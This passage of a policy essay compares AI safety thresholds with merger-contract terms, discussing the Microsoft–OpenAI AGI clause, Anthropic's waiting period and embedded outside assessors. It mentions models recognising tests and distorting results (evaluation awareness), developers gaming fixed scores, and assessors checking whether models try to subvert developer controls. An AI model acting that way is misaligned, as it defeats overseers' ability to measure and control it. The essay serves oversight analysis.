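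The European Union's fines are large enough to influence a large developer. For example, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe 3 percent of it, or $1.5 billion. With the same 60 percent accuracy, though, a case would have to cost between $600 million and $900 million to screen out weak claims, far more than lawyers and experts are likely to charge. Litigation is therefore too cheap, relative to a penalty of that size, to work as a screen. The European Commission has less need for such a screen because it can evaluate a model itself.

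### What a fixed score would get wrong

Some advantages of vague AI thresholds don't depend on the cost of a lawsuit. Tests for dangerous abilities miss some dangerous models and flag some safe ones. If 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags nine of those 10 and nine of the 90 safe ones, a rule that stopped every flagged model would stop as many safe models as dangerous ones. If stopping each safe model costs $200 million, these false alarms would cost $1.8 billion. A vague threshold would leave experts room for judgment, which might avoid some of that cost.

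Whether they should try depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If releasing a dangerous model does $10 billion of damage on average, it makes sense to stop any model with more than a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. A flagged model has a 50 percent chance, so the experts would need very strong evidence to clear it. The developer can release an unflagged model, since its chance is only about 1.2 percent. If the damage were $100 billion, the cutoff would be 0.2 percent, and the developer should hold back even unflagged models because the test would be too inaccurate to justify any release by itself.

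A developer that knows the threshold score in advance can also game it, for instance by training the model on questions similar to the test's. The model itself may distort the result if it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, among the reasons not to rely on tests run just before release. Evaluators with a vague standard can disregard a suspiciously low score.

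Numerical thresholds can also become outdated, because developers must choose them before they know how fast models will improve. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate.

### A trigger that the developer judges and can rewrite

The discretion that lets evaluators disregard a low score also lets a developer explain away a high one. In a merger dispute, each company's lawyers challenge the other's reading of "material" before an independent judge. An AI developer's own executives apply its threshold, often while a release is waiting.

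Choi and Triantis point out that companies choose a numerical test at signing, when both want the deal to succeed, but argue about a vague term after their interests have diverged. A developer's interests change similarly. Before it trains a model, it doesn't know whether the threshold will be inconvenient, so it can choose a number fairly impartially. Once it has a valuable model, it has a reason to prefer a lenient reading of a vague threshold. It can rewrite a number too, but outsiders would notice a change from two to three more easily than a change in what its staff consider "plausible".

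A wrong decision about an MAE also does limited damage. In Choi and Triantis's investment example, the buyer can at worst pay $100 million for a company worth $50 million, and that loss is the seller's gain. If the first mistake about an AI threshold leads to a catastrophe such as an engineered epidemic, a court can't reverse the harm by later ruling on what a vague term meant. This favors using judgment to add to the safeguards a score requires, but not to waive any of them.

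### The AGI provision between Microsoft and OpenAI

The closest commercial parallel is a provision between Microsoft and OpenAI, with billions of dollars at stake. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the provision through the companies' public statements. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves about as much room for argument as "material" does. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

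OpenAI and Microsoft later set a numerical threshold in an undisclosed 2023 agreement, which the news site The Information described in December 2024. Under the agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This was a proxy for Microsoft's return on its investment more than for intelligence. The companies could still dispute whether the threshold had been met, because the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, whether or not OpenAI had earned them.

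In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also made less depend on the panel's decision by having Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The following February the companies confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged.

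Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft gave up the AGI clause. Under the terms of April 27, 2026, OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Willison infers that the clause is gone. The Decoder reports the same, and adds that both companies describe the new terms as clearer and more predictable.

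This provision met the conditions for screening better than safety thresholds do. Microsoft had money at stake, and OpenAI knew the most about its own systems and would have had to make its case to the panel. The companies still replaced the trigger with dates and a cap. This is only one example, and they were renegotiating much else at the time, including Microsoft's exclusive rights. They could use dates because the provision divided money between them, but a date is a poor substitute for a safety threshold, since the danger depends on what a model can do.

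Before the expert panel could police a safety threshold, outside experts would also need the power to raise the question of whether a model had reached it. The panel would have acted only after OpenAI declared AGI, which made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from the declaration. A developer usually gains by denying that a model has reached a safety threshold, so a panel that waited for a declaration might never meet.

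### The terms around the trigger

Merger lawyers can leave "material" undefined partly because other terms in the contract cover much of the same risk. Mirae, for example, got out of its hotel purchase because of a covenant about daily operations. AI commitments have weaker counterparts to most of these terms.

| Term in a merger | Nearest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Covenants with exact limits | Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Anthropic adopted it alone, as an experiment |
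| Listed exceptions, such as recessions | OpenAI's right to relax safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without them | The public bears the added risk without having agreed to it |
| Reverse termination fee, usually 2 to 4 percent of the price | SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue |
| Buyer's right to inspect the target | Outside assessors' access to staff and records | The developer agrees to it voluntarily |
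| A fast, expert court | The same assessors' published findings | The assessors can't order the developer to do anything |

The waiting period is the most precise of these. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise and calls it hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of models to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to extremely capable AI, so the waits would total 84 days.

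Amodei proposes a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for a future law, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Over six generations, that would total 360 to 540 days. Parekh also notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, even though Amodei had also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't expect these steps to cost much. An exact promise is easy to check but may still require very little. It is also still partly vague, because someone has to decide whether a model advances the frontier.

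### Assessors inside the companies

In *Akorn*, Fresenius could prove that the target's data were unreliable because its contract let its experts inspect them. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside assessors similar access to their work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues that earlier arrangements brought assessors in too late in development. It says the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose long before the model was finished, and that testing the finished model could not have caught it.

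Anthropic's previous terms gave reviewers little independence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, though it made no redactions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces much broader access for a team from METR and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. A Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance,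 such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic had looser terms, under which the company could redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But without that evidence, the assessment is much less useful as a precedent than a Delaware judge's opinion, which sets out the facts in enough detail for lawyers to apply it to the next dispute.

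OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16) names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrower than the promise suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with defined limits on access, to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

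NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He quotes Apollo's account of the publication rules, under which OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

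A formal attestation resembles a seller's representation in a merger agreement. If OpenAI made a false attestation about catastrophic risk and Apollo published it, the attorney general might have a claim under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. That claim would be easier to prove than one about whether a model could "significantly help" an attacker.

The assessors can therefore supply some of the information and expertise that AI thresholds lack, but they don't change what a developer loses by ignoring them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed an early warning threshold, but Anthropic's executives still decide whether to go ahead. A developer could give such findings more influence by promising a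 fixed response, such as a 60-day wait whenever its assessors consider a crossing plausible, but neither company appears to have done so.
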